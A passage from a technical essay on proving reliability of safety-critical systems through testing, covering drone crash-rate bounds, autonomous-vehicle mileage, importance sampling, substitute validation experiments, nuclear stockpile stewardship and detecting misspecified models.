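because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. After $n$ clean flights, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is therefore about $3/n$. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 clean flights.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% figure means a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the limit. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the flights.

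A drone that meets the requirement can easily fail this test:

| True crash rate | Crashes expected in 30,000 flights | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

A drone twice as safe as required would fail the test 78% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing at the same confidence level, the team would have to plan about 194,000 flights, expect about ten crashes, and allow up to 12.

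The rule also requires independent flights. If the weather makes each afternoon's ten flights all succeed or all fail, 30,000 flights count as only 3,000, and the limit rises to 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a cautious method for such cases. In its analysis, failures increase the amount of testing required, and consecutive failures increase it even more.

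The drone must also stay the same throughout testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. A team that fixes a fault after 20,000 flights has to start counting again, unless it has another argument for including the earlier flights.

### Road miles and flight software

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this rule to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

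That is the best case, and estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone.

One objection is that Kalra and Paddock assume too small a fleet. In a 2025 mailing-list exchange, Derek Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show *before* mass operation. Running 100,000 cars on public roads is mass operation, and the people around those cars bear the risk of the experiment. Strigini's point seems right, although data from a large fleet are still valuable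 for deciding whether the fleet should stay on the road.

Testing aircraft software would take far longer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once every $10^{10}$ hours on average, so the average wait for one failure would be 1.14 million years with a single copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. A reliable estimate would need more than one failure.

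Butler and Finelli also examined *reliability growth models*, which predict a program's failure rate from how it has fallen as programmers fixed each bug. They fitted such a model to data from six programs. For one program, it predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The shortest time among the six was 45,000 years.

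Faster testing helps if each test takes much less time than the situation it represents. Engineers could demonstrate the same reliability in 16 days for a system that handles one input a month and can be tested on ten a second. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second, so Butler and Finelli saw no such shortcut for it. Engineers can run a simulated controller faster than real time, but they need evidence that the simulation is accurate.

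### What reduces the number of flights

Engineers can support the same 1 in 10,000 limit with far fewer flights if they assume more. The figures below come from simple drone examples.

| Evidence | Flights for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Clean flights alone | 30,000 | None |
| Clean flights and prior knowledge | 17,300 | The team is right to be 80% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 |
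| Measured distance from a wall | About 300 | A normal distribution describes the distances all the way to the wall |
| Clean flights in severe gusts | 29 | Severe gusts occur on 1 flight in 1,000 and cause every crash |

#### Prior knowledge

A team that has inspected the design, tested the parts and verified the controller in a model has reasons to expect few crashes. Bayes' rule can combine these reasons with the flight record, but it requires a full prior distribution over crash rates, which engineers can rarely justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference* doesn't require a full prior. *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) starts from a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value, and uses whichever prior fits that belief and gives the least favourable conclusion.

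For the drone, suppose the team has confidence $\theta$ that the crash rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is at most $b$. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ clean flights, the team's confidence in $b$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

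With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 100,000 and $b$ at 1 in 10,000, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Confidence before the flights | Clean flights |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

In the last row, the claim depends entirely on the earlier evidence. A weak prior can require more flights than the $3/n$ rule, because the two methods are for different questions. The earlier belief must also concern a rate clearly below the one the team wants to show. If $\varepsilon$ equals $b$, no number of clean flights raises the guaranteed confidence, because the least favourable prior puts all its probability at almost the same rate.

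Zhao and colleagues conclude that this approach supports useful claims for some targets, but that others remain too demanding to verify in practice. Strigini adds that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it, an argument he and Bev Littlewood made about airliners in 1993. Suppose a new type flies 5,000 hours before certification. If its accident rate is $10^{-9}$ per hour, the chance of no accidents is 99.9995%. At a rate a hundred times higher, the chance is still 99.95%, so a clean record barely helps distinguish the two rates.

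Circular reasoning is a particular danger here. Suppose a team has a proof that the drone's crash rate *in the model* is below 1 in 100,000. This justifies 80% confidence that the real rate is that low only if the team is also at least 80% confident that the model is accurate enough for the proof to apply to the real drone. The team can't then use its confidence in the real rate as evidence that the model is accurate.

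#### Near misses and lesser harms

Less serious events are more common, so they take less time to count. Kalra and Paddock's rule requires 275 million miles for deaths, but only 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes for this reason. He argued that seat belts and air bags would still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal in a driverless car. Thomas (2016) replied that the figure holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers.

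Using crash counts to estimate deaths also assumes a stable ratio between the two. For human drivers, there are about 174 reported crashes for each death. A self-driving car that avoids nearly all minor bumps but occasionally fails to see a lorry while driving at full speed could have a low crash rate but a high death rate.

Measuring the safety margin provides even more information, because every flight yields a number. Suppose the drone's smallest distance from a wall averages 1.0 m over 100 flights, with a standard deviation of 0.25 m. A crash, at a distance of zero, would be four standard deviations below the average. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the estimated crash rate is 1 in 31,600, and the 95% upper limit is about 1 in 4,400. Recording only that none of the 100 flights crashed gives a much looser upper limit of 3 in 100.

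The improvement depends entirely on the shape of the distribution far from the measured values. If one flight in 1,000 meets a vortex that throws the drone against the wall, the true crash rate is more than 30 times the estimate, and 100 flights would have a 90% chance of not meeting one. Margins are therefore most useful if the team understands what causes small margins and can check that the margin shrinks gradually as conditions become more severe.

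#### Making rare events common

A team can also seek out dangerous conditions and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. Let $P(x)$ be the natural probability of conditions $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability with which the team tests them. The estimated crash rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\text{crash in flight } i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

If the team tests a condition 1,000 times as often as it occurs naturally, each crash in it counts for one thousandth.

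Suppose severe gusts occur on 1 flight in 1,000 and cause all the crashes. The overall crash rate is then below 1 in 10,000 if the drone crashes in fewer than 10% of severe gusts, and 29 flights in severe gusts without a crash are enough to show this. If the real crash rate in severe gusts is 5%, the team should expect about 1.5 crashes in those 29 flights. It would expect about the same number in 30,000 ordinary flights, so testing in severe gusts saves time but doesn't reduce the expected number of crashes.

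It also depends on knowing how common the gusts are. If they occur on 1 flight in 200, the 29 flights support a limit of only 1 in 2,000. Crashes from other causes would go unnoticed, and one such crash in every 5,000 ordinary flights could make the true rate three times the original limit.

Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance sampling to test a self-driving car in simulated traffic (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The surrounding cars mostly behave like recorded human drivers, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre. Feng, Yan and colleagues had already shown that a few such changes can greatly reduce the test miles required without biasing the result (*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, 2021).

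In the 2023 method, a neural network learns when the hostile moves are most informative. This is hard to learn because almost all driving is uneventful, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data. On a simulated two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 tests on average, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. At a simulated roundabout, it took 3,760 tests instead of 8.9 million.

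The motorway results confirm that faster testing can involve more crashes. The crash rate per test was 1.58 in 10 million in natural traffic and 3.2 in 1,000 in hostile traffic. At these rates, the natural test would have involved about 30 crashes and the accelerated one about 290. These crashes do no harm in a simulator. For later tests, Feng and colleagues drove a real car on two empty test tracks and had it react to virtual traffic, so that a collision with another car would not damage anything.

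The correction makes the result unbiased only relative to the traffic model. If real drivers do something dangerous that the model never produces, the test can't include it. Even within the model, a badly chosen method of seeking danger can give a wrong estimate. In one variant of the training, the hostile cars caused more and more crashes, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Engineers should therefore check an accelerated test against ordinary testing on a problem where both are feasible, as Feng and colleagues did.

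*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead selects test cases from a very large study of real driving. The method looks for a set that represents normal conditions and includes the high-risk ones. Using real driving data reduces the dependence on a traffic model, but the study can contain only situations that occurred during recording.

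### Setting a risk budget

To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below some limit by counting crash-free flights, the team has to fly enough times that a drone exactly at the limit would have a 95% chance of crashing at least once. The test would therefore probably destroy a bad drone. If the team is already nearly sure that there will be no crash, they learn little from a crash-free result.

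Suppose existing evidence puts the crash risk at no more than 1 in 1,000 per flight, and the team accepts a 5% chance of losing a drone. They can make 51 flights. If all are clean, the $3/n$ rule gives a limit of about 6%, nearly 60 times as high as the one they started with. The risk is therefore worth taking mainly for the measurements that the flights provide. A team can plan how to spend this risk as follows:

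1. List the possible harms and separate those that the team can recover from. A lost drone can be a budgeted expense. Keeping people out of the test area is better than giving their safety a share of the budget.
2. Set a limit for the whole campaign, including repeated flights. If the team accepts a 5% chance of losing any drone, the expected number of crashes must stay below about 0.05. If they have spares and accept a 5% chance of losing more than two, it can be 0.82, or 16 times as much, provided that crashes are independent.
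3. Charge each planned flight with its worst-case crash probability across the plausible models, as in ActSafe. If one of the models is accurate enough, the sum of these probabilities is an upper limit on the expected number of crashes.
4. Compare experiments by how much they reduce uncertainty about the candidate policy's crash risk for each unit of budget. In the straight-line wind example, flights at lower speeds use less of the budget if a flight at 12 m/s is more than nine times as risky. The team should still keep some of the budget for higher speeds, to check that the line stays straight.
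5. Fly in small batches, starting with the safest. After each batch, refit the model, recalculate the risks and subtract what the batch used. The unused allowance from a clean flight shouldn't go back into the budget, because the team took the risk whether or not the drone crashed.
6. Decide beforehand what will stop the campaign. A crash should stop it until the team understands the cause, and so should a margin far outside the predicted range. Both suggest that the remaining flights are riskier than the team thought.

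Separate limits for each batch are not enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, which ties each stage of a vehicle's deployment to a conservative estimate of its chance of running without failure for a set future period. Early stages are small, and later ones can grow as evidence accumulates.

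The team also needs an overall limit, because the risk accumulates across batches of flights. Suppose a drone has made 1,000 clean flights, and the team considered every crash rate equally likely beforehand. The drone can then make another 52 flights with a 95% chance of no crash. If the team applies the same rule after each clean batch, the drone will reach 30,000 flights after about 66 batches. But the chance of getting that far without a crash is only 3%, even though every batch met its limit.

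If the team changes the controller partway through testing, some of the earlier evidence may no longer count. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* also cites methods for carrying over some of that evidence if engineers can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. But a fix for one kind of gust may make the drone perform worse in another, so the team should repeat some of the earlier flights before relying on that assumption, and reserve part of the budget for them.

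If the most important remaining experiment would exceed the budget, the team can restrict the drone to conditions they have already tested. If the drone has to operate beyond those conditions, they need to get the data without flying it there.

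## Substitute experiments for states that cannot be entered

No responsible team would fly a drone into a violent gust above a crowded street just to test its model. It could fly a cheaper drone over an empty field, put a scale model in a wind tunnel, or test one rotor on a bench. But the team's model might pass any of these tests and still be wrong about the street. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* that agreement with measurements ensures only that a model can predict the measured quantities under the tested conditions. By itself, it implies nothing about unobserved quantities or conditions outside the tested range.

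*Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme and Laforest, 2023) proposes a way to choose the substitute. The method designs a *validation experiment*, which tests a model's predictions, whereas designs based on Fisher information help engineers fit the model's parameters. It searches for a feasible test in which the model's output depends on its inputs in nearly the same way as in the conditions the model must predict. The hope is that any error in the model will then have similar effects in both.

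### Matching a model's sensitivities

The *prediction scenario* $x_{\text{pred}}$ describes the conditions that the engineers want to predict, and the *validation scenario* $x_{\text{val}}$ describes the test they can run. Each lists the things an experimenter would set, such as an object's mass and speed. The model also has uncertain parameters $\theta$, such as the viscosity of air, which must have the same values in both scenarios. The engineers want to predict a *quantity of interest* $q$. Its *influence matrix* is

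$$M_q(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla q(x,\theta)\,\nabla q(x,\theta)^\top\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla q$ lists how much $q$ changes for a small change in each setting and each parameter. The expectation averages over the plausible values of $\theta$.

Suppose someone throws a ball straight up from height $u_0$ at speed $v_0$, and we ignore the air. The ball rises to $u_0+v_0^2/2g$, so the gradient with respect to $u_0$ and $v_0$ is $(1,\ v_0/g)$. For launches at 100 and 20 m/s, the influence matrices are

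$$\begin{pmatrix}1&10.2\\10.2&104\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&2.0\\2.0&4.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues measure the distance between two matrices by the spectral norm of their difference, which is the largest factor by which that difference can stretch a vector. Here the distance is 96% of the norm of the first matrix, so the slow launch is a poor substitute for the fast one.

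The full method has four steps:

1. Estimate $\theta$ from existing data. If the prediction is still too uncertain to be useful, stop.
2. Among the tests the laboratory can run, $\mathcal{X}_{\text{lab}}$, find the one whose influence matrix is closest:
$$x_{\text{val}}=\arg\min_{x\in\mathcal{X}_{\text{lab}}}\lVert M_q(x)-M_q(x_{\text{pred}})\rVert.$$
3. Choose what to measure in this test, and when or where, so that the measurement's influence matrix is as close as possible to that of $q$. Divide each matrix by its trace first, because the two quantities may have different units.
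4. Run the test. Accept the model for now if the error is very likely to be within a tolerance chosen beforehand.

Engineers can do steps 2 and 3 before taking any new measurements. If they can test the prediction scenario itself, step 2 selects it or another test that matches equally well.

### A ball that passes the wrong test

Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues use the method to test a model that predicts how high a small ball will rise. The model assumes that air resistance is proportional to speed, which is accurate only for very slow or very small objects. They replace real measurements with a more detailed equation, in which resistance at these speeds grows roughly with the square of speed. The laboratory can't launch the small ball, only balls that weigh 1 to 5 kg and are 5 to 10 cm wide, at speeds of 10 to 120 m/s.

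One obvious choice is a test with the same *Reynolds number*, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the air, which is proportional to an object's width times its speed. The table compares this test with the one from step 2, using drag figures calculated from the detailed equation.

| | Ball to predict | Test matched on Reynolds number | Optimised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.05 kg | 2.5 kg | 1 kg |
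| Diameter | 1 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| Launch speed | 100 m/s | 20 m/s | 100.4 m/s |
| Reynolds number at launch | 67,000 | 67,000 | 670,000 |
| Drag at launch, compared with weight | 45% | 0.9% | 220% |
| Model's error in altitude | 80–110 m | under 0.5 m | 280–310 m |

The model is useless for the small ball, since its predicted height of about 511 m is wrong by 80 m or more. It would probably pass the matched test, where its error is under 0.5 m in a flight of 21 m, but it would fail the optimised test.

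The matched test misleads because the model's mistake barely affects the result. Air flows around the two balls in the same way, and both experience a drag of about 0.22 N at launch, but the model predicts 0.00017 N for both. Because the test ball is 50 times as heavy as the other, the missing drag lowers its peak by only about 9 cm.

In the model, the effect of drag depends on a ball's diameter divided by its mass. This ratio is 0.2 m/kg for the small ball, but at most 0.1 m/kg for the balls available in the laboratory. The optimiser chose the ball with the 0.1 m/kg ratio, which is the widest and lightest available, and a launch speed almost the same as the small ball's.

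For step 3, Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues compared measuring the ball's position with measuring its acceleration. Acceleration was a poor match at all times. Position was a poor match just after launch, when it depends almost entirely on the launch height and speed, but a perfect match at the predicted top of the flight. The ball momentarily stops at the top, so a slight change in timing has no effect on its height.

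They caution that the method can't guarantee a correct verdict. It calculates the sensitivities from the model under test, and the optimised test worked partly by luck, because real drag depends on diameter and speed quite differently from the model's drag. If the model had left out drag, its predictions wouldn't have depended on the ball's mass or diameter, so a 5 kg ball 5 cm wide would have looked as good as the one the optimiser chose. The error with that ball would have been under 30 m, and the model would have passed with a tolerance of 50 m.

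The distance in step 2 also depends on the units. Giving diameters in millimetres instead of metres makes the matrix's diagonal entry for diameter a million times smaller, so diameter has almost no effect on the search. Engineers can avoid this by first dividing each input by its plausible range.

The best test also depends on what the engineers want to predict. In a second example, a planned factory would release pollutant into a river, and engineers can test their model by releasing a smaller amount. Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues found that the best place to release it changed considerably depending on which part of the river they wanted to predict. For one part, the best places for a sensor included the edge of the plume, where the concentration varies most, but not its middle.

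### What carries a result across

Every substitute needs an assumption that connects it to the real conditions.

| Substitute | What must be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scale model | The same forces dominate at both sizes | Shrinking the system changes the balance between forces |
| Reduced-energy test | The response grows with energy in a known way | A threshold lies between the test and the real event |
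| Component test | Engineers know how the parts affect each other | A failure arises only when the parts work together |
| Accident record | The earlier system and conditions were similar | Nobody recorded the conditions, or the flights that survived them |
| Detailed simulation | It includes the physics that the simpler model lacks | Both models share the same mistake |

A scale model can rarely match every property of the full-size system at once. A quarter-scale drone made of the same materials needs four times the wind speed to keep the Reynolds number the same, but half the wind speed to keep the same ratio of aerodynamic force to weight. At half speed, the Reynolds number falls to an eighth of its full-size value. Reactor engineers have a similar problem because, according to *Scaling in nuclear reactor system thermal-hydraulics*, they can't get measured data from reactor accidents.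 They simulate accidents in smaller test facilities instead, and the results play a key role in certifying innovative designs, as Frepoli (2020) describes in *Scaling Analysis of Thermal-Hydraulic Integral Systems*. Repeating a test at several sizes is a useful check. Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues (2024), in *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications*, report that the accuracy of reactor simulation codes may not depend on the scale of the experiment. That is encouraging, though the full-size reactor is still outside the tested range.

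Reduced-energy tests work best when the response is proportional to the input. In the river model, a quarter of the pollutant produces a quarter of the concentration everywhere. A drone's response to gusts is proportional only until its motors reach full power, so tests in gentle gusts would not show how it responds beyond that point.

A substitute experiment can sometimes use a different source of energy. In September 2026, the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the blast mimicked a "decoupled" nuclear explosion, in which a surrounding cavity muffles the seismic waves. Chemical explosives can replace a bomb here because the quantity of interest is ground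 motion, but they would not show whether a particular warhead works.

Component tests can measure an effect that is hard to detect in the whole system. If engineers held a ball in a wind tunnel at a Reynolds number of 67,000 and measured the force on it, they would find more than 1,000 times the drag that the model predicts. The matched conditions were suitable for learning about drag, but the mistake was measuring altitude. But component tests can miss interactions. A drone's motors might each pass a test at full power, and the battery might pass with one motor attached, yet the voltage could collapse when all four motors draw full power together in a gust.

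Accident records come from real extremes, but nobody chose the conditions or installed the right instruments. If 20 drone crash reports all mention gusts above 15 m/s, engineers learn that such gusts are dangerous, but they can't calculate the risk without knowing how many drones flew through similar gusts and landed safely.

Engineers often use detailed simulations to extend the results of a few physical tests to untested conditions. In 2026, Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to crash a truck designed to carry nuclear weapons, with mock weapons on board, into a barrier. According to the test's leader, quoted in *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026), the data will go into a simulation of many different crashes. The simulation helps only if it correctly models the effects involved in those other crashes.

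The ball example shows how easily a simulation can leave its valid range. The formula that stands in for reality is meant for Reynolds numbers below 200,000, but the optimised test starts at 670,000. The drag coefficient, which relates drag to size and speed, is about 0.46 for the small ball. On a real smooth ball, it drops sharply at a Reynolds number of a few hundred thousand. If engineers measured an average of 0.2 in the optimised test, they would be right to reject the old model. But if they then applied that value to the small ball, they would predict a height of 467 m instead of about 423 m.

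### Nuclear weapons without nuclear explosions

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992. It combines nearly all these substitutes to judge whether its ageing weapons still work. *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025), by a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, defends this approach and describes a different method for each kind of change. The laboratories measure the ageing of high explosives directly, use scaled experiments for effects whose equations hold at both scales, and compare old and new samples of materials whose internal structure has changed. They check simulations against non-nuclear experiments and the records of past nuclear tests.

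They then compare the remaining uncertainty with the margin against failure. Suppose the first stage of a weapon must release at least 7 units of energy to set off the second, and the best estimate of its output is 10, so the margin $M$ is 3. If the output could be 1 unit lower than estimated and the threshold 0.5 higher, the uncertainty $U$ is 1.5 and $M/U$ is 2. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* calls this framework sound and valuable, but finds that the laboratories had no agreed definition of $U$. If $M/U=1$ and the errors are normally distributed, the chance of failure is 16% when $U$ means one standard deviation and 2.3% when it means two.

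The National Academies review also distinguishes two situations that the same figure of 90% can describe. If 90% of weapons work and the rest have random defects, using two raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. If there is instead a 90% chance that the model is right and all the weapons work, and otherwise none do, a second weapon does not improve the odds. The same applies to a backup drone with the same controller.

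The framework still depends on simulations, and the review lists several of their weaknesses, including physical effects that they model crudely or leave out. It adds that there is no clear way to judge how close a new problem is to past experiments without relying heavily on experts. Influence matrices are an attempt to measure that closeness, at least for the effects a model includes.

Hopkins and Sharp (2019), in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*, argue that the old tests are a poor match for today's weapons. Nearly all the test records describe newly made devices, whereas today's weapons have aged or had parts replaced. Small changes may have large effects, because the physics is strongly nonlinear and designers often had to optimise the weapons tightly to save weight. Hopkins and Sharp accept that simulations have improved, but they think only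 a record of correct predictions can show that a simulation is good enough, and nobody can build such a record for today's weapons without exploding some of them.

Miller replies that nuclear tests never provided this kind of certainty. There were too few for statistics. Five successful explosions, for instance, would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below 45%. Hardly any of the tests used a weapon as the military intended to use it. Miller also points out that what happens inside an exploding weapon is extremely hard to measure, and that the laboratories have since explained why simulations of some explosions during the testing years seemed to violate the conservation of energy.

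This is a good answer to anyone who wants to count successes, but it doesn't fully answer Hopkins and Sharp, because even one explosion of an aged weapon could expose a wrong simulation, just as one flight of the small ball would expose the wrong drag law. They seem right that this evidence is missing, but that doesn't settle whether it is worth getting. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*, John Browne, a former director of Los Alamos, agrees that testing would increase technical confidence but warns that other countries might start testing too. He suggests an independent review instead, whereas Robert Monroe, a retired vice admiral, wants testing to resume immediately. By October 2026, President Trump had threatened to resume testing, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

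Another way to deal with the mismatch is to keep the weapons close to the ones that were tested. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Academies, 2012) cites an earlier report that expressed confidence in doing without explosive tests, provided the laboratories respected the risks of changing the original design. In *Stockpile Stewardship Charade* (1999), Mello, Lichterman and Weida go further, proposing to maintain the existing weapons, remanufacture parts where necessary, and drop much of the scientific programme. Miller accepts that his approach is valid only for changes well grounded in past test data, with enough margin. This condition is becoming harder to check because the laboratories are starting to consider designs that differ in some details from any they have tested.

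Miller thinks the laboratories' main risk is overconfidence, and that a few demonstration explosions could increase it because they would probably succeed. Any substitute experiment that a team expects its model to pass could make the team overconfident in the same way.

### When the best substitute is a poor match

If even the best feasible test has a very different influence matrix, Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues advise engineers to widen the range of tests they can run or, if the measurement is the problem, to look for a different one. Until then, they advise caution in applying the result to the real conditions. The method sets no maximum acceptable distance, and a universal limit seems unlikely to work because the acceptable distance depends on how much error the decision can tolerate.

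Engineers can make this concrete by comparing sensitivities one parameter at a time. Suppose an error in a drone's drag would shift its path ten times as much in the street as in the substitute test. If the test can detect shifts of 5 cm, it can only rule out drag errors that would shift the drone by more than 50 cm in the street. That is good enough if the drone has a 1 m margin from the wall and drag is the only doubt. If the margin is 30 cm, the test can't show that the drone will clear the wall, however well the model predicts the test results. A second test that is more sensitive to drag might. Several imperfect tests can also cover different parameters, as long as the team has evidence about how the effects combine.

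If the model fails a substitute test, the team should find the cause before rejecting it, because the failure may come from an effect that hardly matters in the street. If the model passes but the test didn't match an important sensitivity, the team still doesn't know whether the drone is safe in the street. It should keep that uncertainty in the safety calculation, and if the drone then no longer meets the specification, keep it out of those winds.

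## Checking the updated model and detecting a wrong model class

After the experiments, engineers refit the model and have to decide whether to trust it. A close fit to the new data is weak evidence, because they chose the experiments by assuming the model had the right form. Its *model class* is the set of all models they can get by changing its parameters. If the real system isn't in that class, the model is misspecified, and the experiments that would be best for a correct model may be unable to reveal the mistake.

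### A curve that the best design cannot detect

In the straight-line wind example, $x=-1$ stands for still air, $x=1$ for 6 m/s and $x=3$ for the 12 m/s that the candidate policy will face. The most precise designs within the safe range took every measurement at $-1$ or $1$. Suppose the real response has a slight curve:

$$y=\theta_0+\theta_1x+0.2x^2+\varepsilon.$$

The extra term equals 0.2 at both ends, so the average readings there are $\theta_0-\theta_1+0.2$ and $\theta_0+\theta_1+0.2$. The line through them has the correct slope $\theta_1$ but a height of $\theta_0+0.2$. At $x=3$, the real value minus the predicted one is

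$$(\theta_0+3\theta_1+1.8)-(\theta_0+0.2+3\theta_1)=1.6.$$

More data at the same two speeds only make the team more confident in the wrong prediction. After 900 measurements, the prediction's calculated standard deviation is 0.1, but its actual error is 16 times that. The residuals (the differences between the readings and the fitted line) don't reveal the error, because a line can always pass exactly through the average readings at two speeds. Holding back some readings as a test doesn't help if they come from the same two speeds.

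The team needs a third speed. With $n/3$ measurements at each of $-1$, 0 and 1, it can estimate the curve's coefficient from the three averages:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\bar y_{-1}+\bar y_{1}}{2}-\bar y_0,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta)=\frac14\left(\frac3n+\frac3n\right)+\frac3n=\frac{4.5}{n}.$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the true coefficient of 0.2 is two standard errors from zero when $0.2=2\sqrt{4.5/n}$, which gives $n=450$. With 450 measurements, the estimate will still fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The team needs about 900 measurements for an 80% chance that the estimate reaches two standard errors.

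At $x=3$, the average of $m$ readings differs from the prediction by 1.6, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt m$ if we ignore the uncertainty in the fitted line. With two readings, the difference exceeds two standard errors. One reading at $x=3$ is as useful for detecting the curve as 288 readings spread over the safe range, however strong the curve is. If the team can safely go only as far as 9 m/s, the difference is 0.6, and it takes 12 readings to exceed two standard errors. The highest safe speed is therefore a good place to check the model, even if the team has already fitted the model precisely.

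### Why adaptive designs can make the mistake worse

An algorithm that seeks information may never choose the experiment that would show its model is wrong. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, prove this for a choice between two experiments. According to the model, the first measures an unknown parameter $\theta$ with some noise, and the second gives zero on average whatever $\theta$ is. In reality, the second has a nonzero average. An algorithm that always chooses the experiment with the most information about $\theta$ picks the first every time, so it grows more certain about $\theta$ without ever observing the error. For example, if a drone model assumes that walls have no effect on the air, then according to that model, hovering beside a wall on a calm day provides no information about any of its parameters.

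The results so far may not redirect the search either. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, point out that in a linear model with a fixed noise level, the most informative next setting doesn't depend on any measured value. The algorithm would therefore follow the same plan even if the readings were nowhere near a straight line. Rainforth and colleagues warn that adaptive designs sometimes get stuck on similar settings, because Bayesian methods account for uncertainty within the model but not for the chance that the model itself is wrong.

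Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements each, in which the true curve was quadratic. When they fitted a quadratic, the adaptive design reduced the prediction error faster than random sampling, though both eventually reached the same level. When they fitted a straight line, the adaptive design ended with a larger error than random sampling. The larger the misspecification, the more the adaptive design's error exceeded that of the best possible line. This excess is called *active-learning bias*, after methods that choose their own training data.

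The same pattern appeared in a simulated study of how people choose between gambles. The model assumed expected utility theory, but the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. In both studies, random sampling drew its measurements from the conditions used in the final test. A drone team usually lacks this advantage, and random flights in calm air would not provide it.

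Callahan and Catanach (2026) show in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* that when the model is wrong, the designs ranked as most informative can become harmful because they lead to confident but incorrect conclusions. This undermines the basic assumption of Bayesian design that a more informative experiment is always better.

### Designs that allow for a wrong model

In *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, Box and Draper (1959) considered an experimenter who fits a line between $-1$ and 1 when the truth is quadratic. They chose the measurement points to minimise the average squared error from noise and curvature together. The points should be as far apart as possible if noise is the only source of error, but their root-mean-square distance from the centre should be 0.58 if curvature is the only source. When both contribute equally, the best distance is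 0.62, so the best design is almost the same as it would be without noise. For the curve $0.2x^2$, the two contributions are equal at about 500 measurements.

Box and Draper also wanted the design to reveal the curve, which favours measuring at the centre as well as further out. But their advice is for predictions inside the measured range. Spreading the points symmetrically at a distance of 0.58 raises the error at $x=3$ slightly, from 1.6 to 1.73, but the drone team can now see the problem in the residuals.

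#### Robust criteria

Newer methods change the score that ranks experiments. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, start by splitting the prediction error. Let $f^*$ be the real response, $\bar f$ the best approximation in the model class and $\hat f$ the fitted model. Averaged over the conditions of use,

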